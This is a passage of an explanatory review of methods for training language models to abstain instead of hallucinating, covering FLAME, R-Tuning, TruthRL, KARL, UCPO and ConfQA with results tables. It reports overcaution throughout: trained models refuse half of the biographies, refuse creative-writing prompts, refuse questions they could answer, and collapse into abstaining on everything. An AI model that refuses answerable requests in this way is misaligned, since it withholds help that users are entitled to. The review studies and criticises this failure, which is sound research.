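If training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination, developers could instead train the model on text it wrote itself, which should contain only information it already has. FLAME, a method from 2024, does this for questions that call for factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues compared it with other methods on the same 3,468 conversation openings. The table shows the results for the 500 biographies. The paper reports the number of supported claims and their share of the total, and the number of unsupported claims is calculated from those two figures.

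| Training method | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported claims lost per unsupported one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | – |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | none avoided |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | less than 0.01 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 0.35 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 0.36 |

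FLAME, which trains a model on its own answers, did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Those answers include mistakes, and training on an answer that wrongly calls someone a film director makes that error more probable. Evidence Rewrite checks the claims in the model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. This avoids many errors but shortens the biographies.

UNITcut and Recall Rewrite start from the human-written answer instead and delete whatever the model doesn't seem to know. To identify what to delete, UNITcut uses the probability the model gives to each claim, and Recall Rewrite uses the test with five questions. When too little is left to answer the prompt, Recall Rewrite can substitute a refusal. HALT, another method for longer answers, also removes the uncertain parts. Its threshold is adjustable, so a developer can choose how much detail to give up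 for fewer errors.

Becker and colleagues present Recall Rewrite as the most factual method, and it leaves the fewest unsupported claims. But their main score overstates how factual it is, because the score counts a refusal as a fully supported answer and the model refused half of the biographies. UNITcut avoided about 2,900 unsupported claims while losing almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite avoided about 4,100 more than UNITcut but lost about 2,500 more supported claims, or 0.6 for each additional unsupported claim avoided. It is therefore the better choice only if avoiding one unsupported claim is worth more than losing 0.6 supported ones.

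The trade-off was worse on WildHalu, a set of 500 entities on which the ordinary model made fewer mistakes. Recall Rewrite lost about 1.5 supported claims there for each unsupported one it avoided. The model also refused prompts when refusing made no sense. On a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

### An admission of uncertainty

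Gekhman and colleagues took their training set, in which the model did not know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know", leaving everything else the same. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, correct answers fell from 43.0 to 36.3 and wrong ones from 57.0 to 22.4, so the model lost about one correct answer for every five errors it avoided. Long training also no longer reduced accuracy. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, because the training set no longer taught it unfamiliar facts.

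Most methods of this kind follow the same recipe:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Grade its answers against the reference answers.
3. Relabel the questions that it fails with an expression of uncertainty.
4. Train the model on the result.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested R-Tuning, the best-known early version, on three LLaMA-type models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The model answers each training question once. If its answer matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" one. The target for both sets is the true answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. Because R-Tuning in its main form keeps the true answer in both sets, it still teaches the model unfamiliar facts, which Gekhman and colleagues later warned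 against. However, it makes only one pass through the data, so it probably avoids most of the harm.

A second version does replace the answer, as ConfQA does. Trained this way, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions in ParaRel, a set of questions about single facts, and got 87% of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 67% right. The second version therefore lost one correct answer for each error avoided, compared with two if answers were withheld at random. On kinds of fact that were not in the training set, it lost about 0.4 correct answers for each error avoided, compared with about 0.7 at random.

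Small models did poorly on harder material. On four-option multiple-choice exam questions, OpenLLaMA-3B abstained 94% of the time and got only 22% of the remaining questions right, no better than guessing. When a model knows almost nothing about a subject, nearly every training label is "unsure", and the few questions it still answers may not be the ones it knows.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the grading step more thorough. They sampled ten answers to each of about 87,000 trivia questions from Llama-2-7b-chat and used the share of correct answers as the model's confidence. If that share fell below a threshold, the training target was a fixed refusal beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Otherwise the target was a correct answer the model had produced, so the training set contained no unfamiliar facts. They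 called the result an Idk ("I don't know") dataset. In their main experiments the threshold was 1.0, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten still counted as unknown.

The fine-tuned model answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% incorrectly, and it refused the rest. Many of these refusals were unnecessary, because the original model could answer 45% of the questions by the researchers' strict test, and the fine-tuned model refused more than two-fifths of those. Telling the original model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know produced correct answers to 37.4% of the questions, but far more errors. Unnecessary refusals were less common in larger models, at 10.8% of all questions for Llama-2-70b-chat compared with 19.2% for the 7b model.

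Cheng and colleagues' main measure, the truthful rate, counts both correct answers and refusals of questions labelled unknown. At a threshold of 1.0, it also counts refusals of questions that the model would usually get right. Counting these refusals is part of why the rate rises with the threshold, and it makes a cautious model look better than many users would find it.

Later papers report the same weakness in these methods. According to *Do I Really Know?* (2026), training on labels from such tests of knowledge reduces errors largely by making the model abstain more, often on questions that the original model answered correctly. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that abstention training can also leave the model abstaining too little, so that it still hallucinates. It proposes labels based on the model's internal beliefs.

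### Partial knowledge

A single cut-off treats a question the model gets right one time in five much like one it never gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that uses the whole range. The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and took the share of correct answers as its knowledge score, K. The score sets how strongly the example influences training:

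$$w = \frac{5K + 1}{6}$$

A fact that the model always gets right has a weight of 1. One that it never gets right has a weight of one sixth, and its target is still the true answer, followed by a special token that means "I don't know". Developers can treat this token as an abstention or switch it off.

The method flagged far fewer correct answers as doubtful than R-Tuning did on general, medical and science questions. On the general set, HaluEval, it flagged 11% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. The chosen measures give little information about unflagged errors, but these can be calculated from the reported accuracy and the precision of the flags. The table gives the outcomes per 100 questions.

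| Question set | Method | Correct, not flagged | Wrong, not flagged | Correct, flagged | Wrong, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 15 | 7 | 15 | 62 |
| HaluEval (general) | Knowledge score | 26 | 31 | 3 | 40 |
| MedQA (medical) | R-Tuning | 5 | 8 | 15 | 72 |
| MedQA (medical) | Knowledge score | 14 | 40 | 4 | 41 |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 36 | 9 | 29 | 26 |
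| SciQ (science) | Knowledge score | 60 | 29 | 2 | 8 |

The knowledge score method rarely abstains on questions it would have answered correctly, because it abstains much less often than R-Tuning, but it also lets through three to five times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer (the factuality score), R-Tuning scores higher on the general and medical questions and the knowledge score method scores higher on science. With a penalty of 3, R-Tuning scores higher on all three. These results don't show that either method is better in general at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the two methods answered very different shares of the questions.

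SEAL works on single tokens. As *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* describes it, training compares the model's most probable next token with the correct one. When they differ, training moves part of the target probability from the correct token to a special token for rejecting the answer. This needs no separate round of questions, but the tokens can also differ because the model words a correct answer differently.

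The labels depend heavily on the method. Suppose we ask a model for Scott McGrew's occupation, and its most probable answer is "film director", but it says "journalist" in two of ten samples, or in one of five.

| Method | Grade | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | "Journalist" |
| R-Tuning | its one answer is wrong | "Journalist", then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning with replacement | its one answer is wrong | an expression such as "It is not known" |
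| Idk dataset, threshold 1.0 | 2 of 10 correct | the fixed refusal |
| Idk dataset, threshold 0.2 | 2 of 10 correct | "Journalist" |
| Knowledge score | 1 of 5 correct | "Journalist", at one third of full weight |
| SEAL | most probable token is wrong | "Journalist", with some probability on the rejection token |

### Labels that go out of date

A label such as "unsure" describes a particular model at a particular time, but fine-tuning changes the model without updating the labels. If training on related facts leads the model to say "journalist" reliably, training on the old label still teaches it to refuse. Conversely, in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on facts that the model had always got right fell by 15 points during training, and labels made beforehand would still mark them all as known. The same problem arises whenever a developer reuses a dataset for the next version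 of a model.

Cheng and colleagues tested an extreme case by training Llama-2-7b-chat on Idk datasets whose labels came from the answers of two other models of the same size, Mistral and Baichuan2. Its correct answers fell from 28.6% of the test questions to 18.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Some of that drop occurred because the borrowed datasets contained more refusals, which would make any model refuse more, whether or not its knowledge matched the labels. But the share of truthful responses also fell, from 74.8% to 69.0% and 61.9%.

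Repeating the grading during training would keep the labels up to date, but it takes a lot of computation when each question needs ten answers. SEAL partly avoids outdated labels by making its comparison during training. Reinforcement learning also grades new answers at every step. *KARL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and reports that methods with labels fixed in advance, including R-Tuning, generalise less well.

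### Labels without reference answers

All the methods described so far, except FLAME and UNITcut, need known correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant of R-Tuning that identifies uncertain questions without using correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy, and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. Semantic-entropy fine-tuning does the same with semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording.

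The variant generally ranked its answers at least as well as ordinary R-Tuning. It also beat a model with ordinary fine-tuning whose confidence the researchers measured by asking it each test question ten times. On ParaRel with LLaMA-13B, average precision, which is high when correct answers come at the top of the ranking, was 95.4 for the trained model and 89.4 for repeated sampling. Part of this advantage may come from ties, because the share of ten samples that agree can take only ten values, whereas the trained model gives a continuous score. That possibility weakens the case for training over selective answering, although the trained model also needs only one answer per question instead of ten.

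*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) uses a signal that takes even less compute. The model answers each training question once, and the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens is recorded as its score. The training target is "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest scores and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the others. Under this method, the target for the Scott McGrew question would be either "I'm not sure" or "film director", depending only on the probability the model assigned to "film director".

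They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen3 families on 700 questions from two sets of short factual questions. No person or thing in the test questions appeared in the development questions. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model with R-Tuning-style labels, replacing the answer with "I'm not sure" wherever the model had been wrong. They then adjusted the label-free threshold so that both versions answered about the same share of questions. They used a separate model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge the answers.

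The table gives the risk for each version. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming the untrained models answered every question.

| Model | Risk, untrained | Risk, with labels | Risk, label-free | Coverage, label-free | Correct answers lost per error avoided, label-free | Same, withholding at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 0.28 | 0.41 |
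| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Both kinds of training cut the risk sharply by making the models abstain on most questions. Qwen3 4B answered only 9% of the questions. The researchers also trained models to answer the doubtful questions with extra emphasis instead of abstaining. This didn't reduce errors, but they checked it on only 250 questions.

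For every model, the 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlapped, so the researchers detected no difference between training with and without labels. This doesn't show that the two are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. Trained without labels, Qwen3 1.7B answered about 56 of the 700 questions and got about 16 of them wrong. With so few answers, its true risk could plausibly be from about 17% to 40%. That range includes the labelled version's 31.6%, but it also includes results ten points better or worse than the label-free version's.

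To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run such a test. They also trained each version only once, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs. If the small remaining gaps in coverage helped either method, they helped the label-free one. The labelled method's labels came from text matching, which can mark a correct but differently worded answer as wrong, so better labels might have improved its results.

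The label-free method clearly can't catch confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for the signal to flag. In the settings of the table above, however, the label-free models answered at most about 7% of all questions wrongly, so the 36% must come from a much looser threshold, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper's claim of about seven useful abstentions for each wasted one probably also comes from such a threshold, since the table implies between 1.6 and 4.

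A developer would still need a loose threshold to keep most of the correct answers, and at that setting most of the remaining errors are confident ones. The method also trains the model to repeat these errors, because it uses the model's own answer as the target whenever the model's confidence is high. Labelled training does mark such errors, but it showed no advantage in the comparison, where both versions abstained so often that few confident errors were left to catch.

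## Rewarding a model for abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids the outdated labels of supervised fine-tuning. The model answers each training question several times, a grader scores every answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model produces new answers at the next step, so the scores reflect its current behavior.

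### One batch of answers

Most methods of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares answers to the same question with one another. If a group of G answers earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

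Suppose a model answers the question about Scott McGrew's occupation eight times. It gives "journalist" once, a wrong occupation three times and "I don't know" four times. Under right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer gets +1 and anything else gets −1, so the average reward across the group of eight is −0.75. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstention 0 instead, which raises the average to (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. The standard deviation happens to be 0.66 in both cases.

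| Response | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | TruthRL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Journalist" | 1 | +1 | +2.65 | +1 | +1.89 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | −1 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Wrong occupation | 3 | −1 | −0.38 | −1 | −1.13 |

Right-or-wrong rewards give an abstention the same score as an error, so training makes both rarer. In this example, TruthRL's rewards make abstentions more common because the reward for abstaining, 0, is above the group average. If the group had contained three correct answers and one wrong one, the average would have been +0.25 and each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.38.

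TruthRL's rewards therefore reinforce abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. With a penalty of λ for errors, they reinforce it when correct answers make up less than λ/(1+λ) of the attempted answers. This is also the probability of being correct below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstention, but the McGrew group is a counterexample.

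If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Meta trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions from CRAG. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, two of which require combining several facts. They ran each test twice, once with the question alone and once with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets. The last column, calculated from the others, compares TruthRL with right-or-wrong training.

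| Model and setting | Untrained: correct / wrong | Right-or-wrong: correct / wrong | TruthRL: correct / wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, question alone | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 0.13 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, question alone | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 0.29 |

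TruthRL gives up some correct answers compared with right-or-wrong training, though far fewer than the 0.4 to 1.1 per avoided error that withholding answers at random would lose. Compared with the untrained models, it loses almost none, and with documents Llama even gained 6.7 correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding 35.3 wrong ones. But that comparison understates the loss, because reinforcement learning also makes a model better at answering, and right-or-wrong training improves it further than TruthRL does.

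Further experiments by Wei and colleagues support the idea that the boundary should change as the model learns. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training, then rewarded the model for abstaining on questions where none was correct. This lowered Llama's average factuality score with documents from 25.6 to 23.2, a drop they attribute to the labels staying fixed during training. They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed collection of better and worse answers, and it scored −10.1. Refreshing the collection after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

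The choice of grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based checker, Llama abstained on nearly every question and got almost no CRAG questions right. Such checkers often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which would make abstaining more rewarding than it should be compared with answering.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, Llama answered 85% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 76% with a reward of 0 and 66% with a reward of +0.5. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced correct answers by 1.1 per 100 questions and errors by 7.5. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by another 6.1 per 100 and errors by only 3.6.

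### A model for each penalty

TruthRL's default rewards suit a user for whom an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues found that frontier models mostly ignore a penalty stated in the prompt, so they put the penalty into training instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation (November 2025), uses the same rewards as TruthRL except that the penalty for an error is λ points, and it trains a separate model for each value of λ.

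They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

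The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show more clearly how many correct answers are lost to avoid errors. With no penalty, Qwen3.5-4B answered 88.6% correctly and 11.4% wrongly. A penalty of 1 gave 87.6% correct and 6.25% wrong, so the model lost about 0.2 correct answers per error avoided. A penalty of 10 gave about 63% correct and 2.75% wrong. Going from 1 to 10 therefore lost about 7 correct answers for each further error avoided, which is worthwhile only at a penalty above 7.

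A developer can recover some of the lost answers by passing each question the model abstains on to a less cautious model. On the puzzles, a chain from λ = 10 down to λ = 0 got 88.1% right, using 2.2 queries on average. But the last model in the chain almost never abstains, so nearly all the remaining 12% must be wrong answers.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models. All these tests used reasoning or medical exam questions, so they don't show how well the method would work for recalling obscure facts.

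### Rewarding agreement

TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation each score abstentions the same way regardless of the model's confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) proposes FISCORE, in which the model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. A second model then groups answers that mean the same thing. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five answers, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group is smaller. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

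If six of the ten answers are "film director" and the other four are all different, the six should be marked "sure" and the four "unsure". Earlier agreement-based methods would have given the whole question a single label.

An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers to stop the model from collecting rewards by settling on one wrong answer. This doesn't remove the problem of confident errors, because "film director" in the example still earns more when the model marks it "sure" than when it marks it "unsure".

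An and Xu trained models on ParaRel. They measured how well each model still answered questions it had originally got right and how well it abstained on those it had got wrong, then combined the two scores with a harmonic mean.

| Llama3-8B trained with | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3% |
| Semantic-entropy labels, supervised | 76.6 | 47.7 | 24.0% |
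| Semantic-entropy labels, reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3% |
| FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7% |

The untrained model got 68.4% of the TriviaQA questions right. R-Tuning did better than FISCORE on ParaRel, the type of question used in training, but abstained far too often on TriviaQA. Most of FISCORE's advantage on TriviaQA seems to come from reinforcement learning itself, which raised the score by 17 points when used with the same semantic-entropy labels. Scoring each answer by its group added another 6 points. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, and FISCORE barely changed its share of correct TriviaQA answers, from 51.7% to 51.3%.

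### The abstention trap

Rewarding abstention can also make a model stop answering. *KARL* traces this to the groups of responses a model produces early in training. Most groups that mix abstentions with other responses contain no correct answer, and in those groups, rewarding abstention even slightly more than an error favours abstention. In a rerun of TruthRL's rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question when the training batches were small. All the responses in each group then received the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

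KARL's reward depends on whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, a correct answer earns +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If it doesn't, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1. In the McGrew group, abstaining would therefore earn −1, the same as a wrong guess, because one answer, "journalist", was correct. In the first stage of training, half the questions use right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. When all the questions in that stage used right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

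| Training | Llama: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 44.5 |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 63.0 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 24.2 |

These are percentages of the NaturalQuestions test questions. KARL keeps more correct answers than TruthRL's rewards do, but it also makes more errors. With Llama, correct answers were 7.8 percentage points higher and errors 5.2 points higher. With Qwen, the increases were 14.4 and 19.1 points. KARL therefore has a higher factuality score with Llama and a lower one with Qwen. If the penalty for errors is raised to 3, it scores lower with both. KARL's own reliability score ranks it first with both models, but that score favours models that answer more often.

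### Why the answer rate collapses

Trained models tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates, with total abstention as the extreme case. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage barely moved when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. The reward sometimes matters, since Wei and colleagues' own experiment moved coverage from 66% to 85%, and the penalty clearly changed behaviour on MATH. But developers can't count on the reward to set the answer rate they want.

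Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how the drift can happen. Let P be the probability that a model answers a question instead of abstaining, and let v be the internal score behind it, so that P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If each question had its own score, training would change it at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = P(1-P)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

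Here m is the average reward for answering the question, and v₀ is the score before training. The term with β is the anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers usually include it to keep training stable.

The factor P(1−P) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers once in a hundred times, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand. So once a model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward for correct answers nor the anchor can do much to make it answer again.

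This doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows, since m is positive for those and v should rise. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own score, training with a weak anchor would lead to nearly the right decisions. But questions share the model's weights. If most questions are too hard, training lowers the general tendency to answer, which lowers P for the easy ones too. By the time the pressure from the hard questions fades, P for the easy ones is so small that their own rewards have almost no effect.

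A model therefore collapses into always abstaining only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share the mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses. The collapse is easy to miss during training because the reward curve rises throughout. A model that loses 0.4 points per question by answering everything can raise its average to 0 by answering nothing.

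GRPO adds a problem of its own. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer with a penalty of λ. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

When answers are rare, the size of the penalty cancels out. A single correct answer would have an advantage of +2.65 and a single wrong answer an equal disadvantage, so training treats every penalty as if it were 1. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only questions it has at least an 82% chance of getting right, but this effect encourages it to answer anything above 50%. When answers are more common, the actual penalty matters and discourages answering questions between 50% and 82%. For these questions, the two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly one in G, where G is the number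 of samples per group, so the group size sets the rate instead of the penalty. This could explain why changing the reward sometimes has little effect.

Che and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easier and harder short factual questions, in which answering everything lost points. They trained the model with a method that omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

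In one run with the 7B model, the answer rate also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a similar collapse and recovery over fewer steps. At a penalty of 10, their puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence that it explains the caution of other trained models. Che and colleagues built their training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and didn't test refusals in ordinary prose. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training questions were probably easy enough that answering scored better on average than refusing. That may be true with documents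 in the prompt. Without them, untrained Qwen got 48.1% of CRAG's test questions wrong and 30.6% right, so answering every question like those would have lost points.

### Attempts at a repair

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed value between them, r_u, for an abstention. They object that abstentions get a negative advantage when the correct share of attempted answers exceeds r_u. But answering then earns more on average than abstaining, so it is hard to call this a fault. Their more serious objection is that when correct answers are rare, the total push towards abstaining outweighs the push towards correct answers. With r_u at 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B drifted to 100% abstention while training on mathematics.

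UCPO compares correct and wrong answers only with each other and gives abstentions a separate advantage, equal to γ times that of a correct answer. If P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group, then with the default settings

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}(1 - P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}P_u$$

In the McGrew group, γ is 0.09 and the advantage of abstaining is about 0.15, compared with 0.38 under TruthRL. As abstentions become more common, γ falls and eventually turns negative, which pushes the model back towards answering. UCPO also discards any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer, including the groups that cause the trap according to KARL.

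This prevented total abstention. After training, Llama abstained on 39% of the mathematics questions and 47% of the multiple-choice questions. The paper's scores imply the following results for Llama, averaged over the question sets of each type.

| Questions | Right-or-wrong: correct / wrong | UCPO: correct / wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% / 80% | 19% / 42% | 0.03 |
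| Multiple choice | 49% / 51% | 36% / 17% | 0.4 |

The result on mathematics is impressive, but on multiple choice the model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, although Zeng and colleagues note that some of these would have been lucky guesses. UCPO fixed the worst failure but did not give developers direct control of the answer rate. Zhang and colleagues later compared it with a model trained only for accuracy, whose doubtful answers they withheld. When both models answered the same share of questions, the one trained with UCPO made more errors.

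Che and colleagues doubt that abstention should be part of training. They instead have the model answer every question and report a confidence c. It earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a larger reward for being correct. Without the reward for correctness, the model could gain on hard questions by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Developers set a confidence threshold for abstaining only after training. With this method, the 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so they haven't shown that a confidence stated in words would work as well. On MATH, however, Mohamadi and colleagues found that whenever errors carried a penalty, their fixed-penalty models scored higher than a model they had trained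 to state its confidence.

If a model could adapt to a threshold set by the user, developers would not need to train a separate one for each penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports some success on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0, the trained models answered every question, with about the same accuracy as a model trained only to be correct. Errors fell quickly as the threshold rose and reached zero at a threshold of 1, though a model that always abstained would also make no errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, which put the target in the prompt, did not produce distinct behaviour at different targets, and proposes a new way to train models to follow them directly.

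## ConfQA: training on single facts from a knowledge graph

ConfQA, which researchers at Meta presented in June 2025, uses supervised fine-tuning on only 3,000 short questions. A developer controls how often the model answers by including or omitting one instruction in the prompt, which is a cruder control than a stated threshold. With the instruction in the prompt, training cut Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers from 20–35% of the questions in four test sets to about 2–5%. The model also gave fewer correct answers, and it almost stopped answering on the hardest set.

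### From the graph to the training set

Huang and colleagues took their training questions from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted mostly from Wikipedia. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program picks an entity and one of its attributes and turns them into a question. The value stored in DBpedia is the reference answer.
2. Llama-3.1-70B, the model to be trained, answers the question.
3. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect.
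4. If the reply is correct, the training target is the reference answer. Otherwise the target is "I am unsure about the answer".
5. The researchers add an instruction to each question, which they call the dampener, and fine-tune the model on the results. The dampener tells the model to answer only if it is confident and otherwise to say that it is unsure.

In one example from the grader's prompt, the question is which country Maharashtra Metro Rail Corporation Limited is located in, and the model's answer is "Maharashtra". Maharashtra is an Indian state and the reference answer is "India", so the grader marks the answer incorrect and the training target becomes "I am unsure about the answer". Training will then teach the model to express doubt, even though the model may be able to state correctly that Maharashtra is in India.

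The other question is who wrote *The Taming of the Shrew* (published in 2002). The reference answer lists William Shakespeare and Roma Gill. The grader accepts "W Shakespeare", so the training target is the reference answer, and the model learns to keep answering. The grader would reject "Roma Shakespeare", which merges the two names.

A program can generate thousands of single-fact questions from a knowledge graph, and the developer can choose how famous their subjects should be. But the graph's errors also end up in the training set. If DBpedia is out of date and the model gives the current answer, the grader marks it wrong, and training teaches the model to express doubt about a correct answer. If the model repeats an error that is in DBpedia, training reinforces the error.

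To control for fame, Huang and colleagues used Head-to-Tail's division of entities into head, torso and tail, three groups with equal total traffic. In an invented graph of 10,000 entities, the head might contain 50 famous ones, the torso 950 and the tail the other 9,000. About nine-tenths of a random sample from that graph would come from the tail. Huang and colleagues instead took 1,000 questions from each group. This should give the model plenty of examples of both targets, because the untrained model gets about half of such questions right.

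The researchers chose to train on 3,000 questions after a trial with 27,000. In that trial, the model did best after about 100 training steps, and further training made it overfit. With 32 processors each handling one question per step, 100 steps cover 3,200 questions. The final run made a single pass through the 3,000 questions at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so it changed the weights fewer than 100 times, and only slightly each time.

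### Results on short questions

Huang and colleagues tested the model on the questions they had used to measure stated confidence: 600 each from DBpedia and IMDb, plus the SimpleQA and CRAG sets. Only the DBpedia questions come from the same source as the training data. For comparison, they trained other versions of the model on DBpedia questions labeled with either R-Tuning or the stricter Idk method. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

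| Model | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
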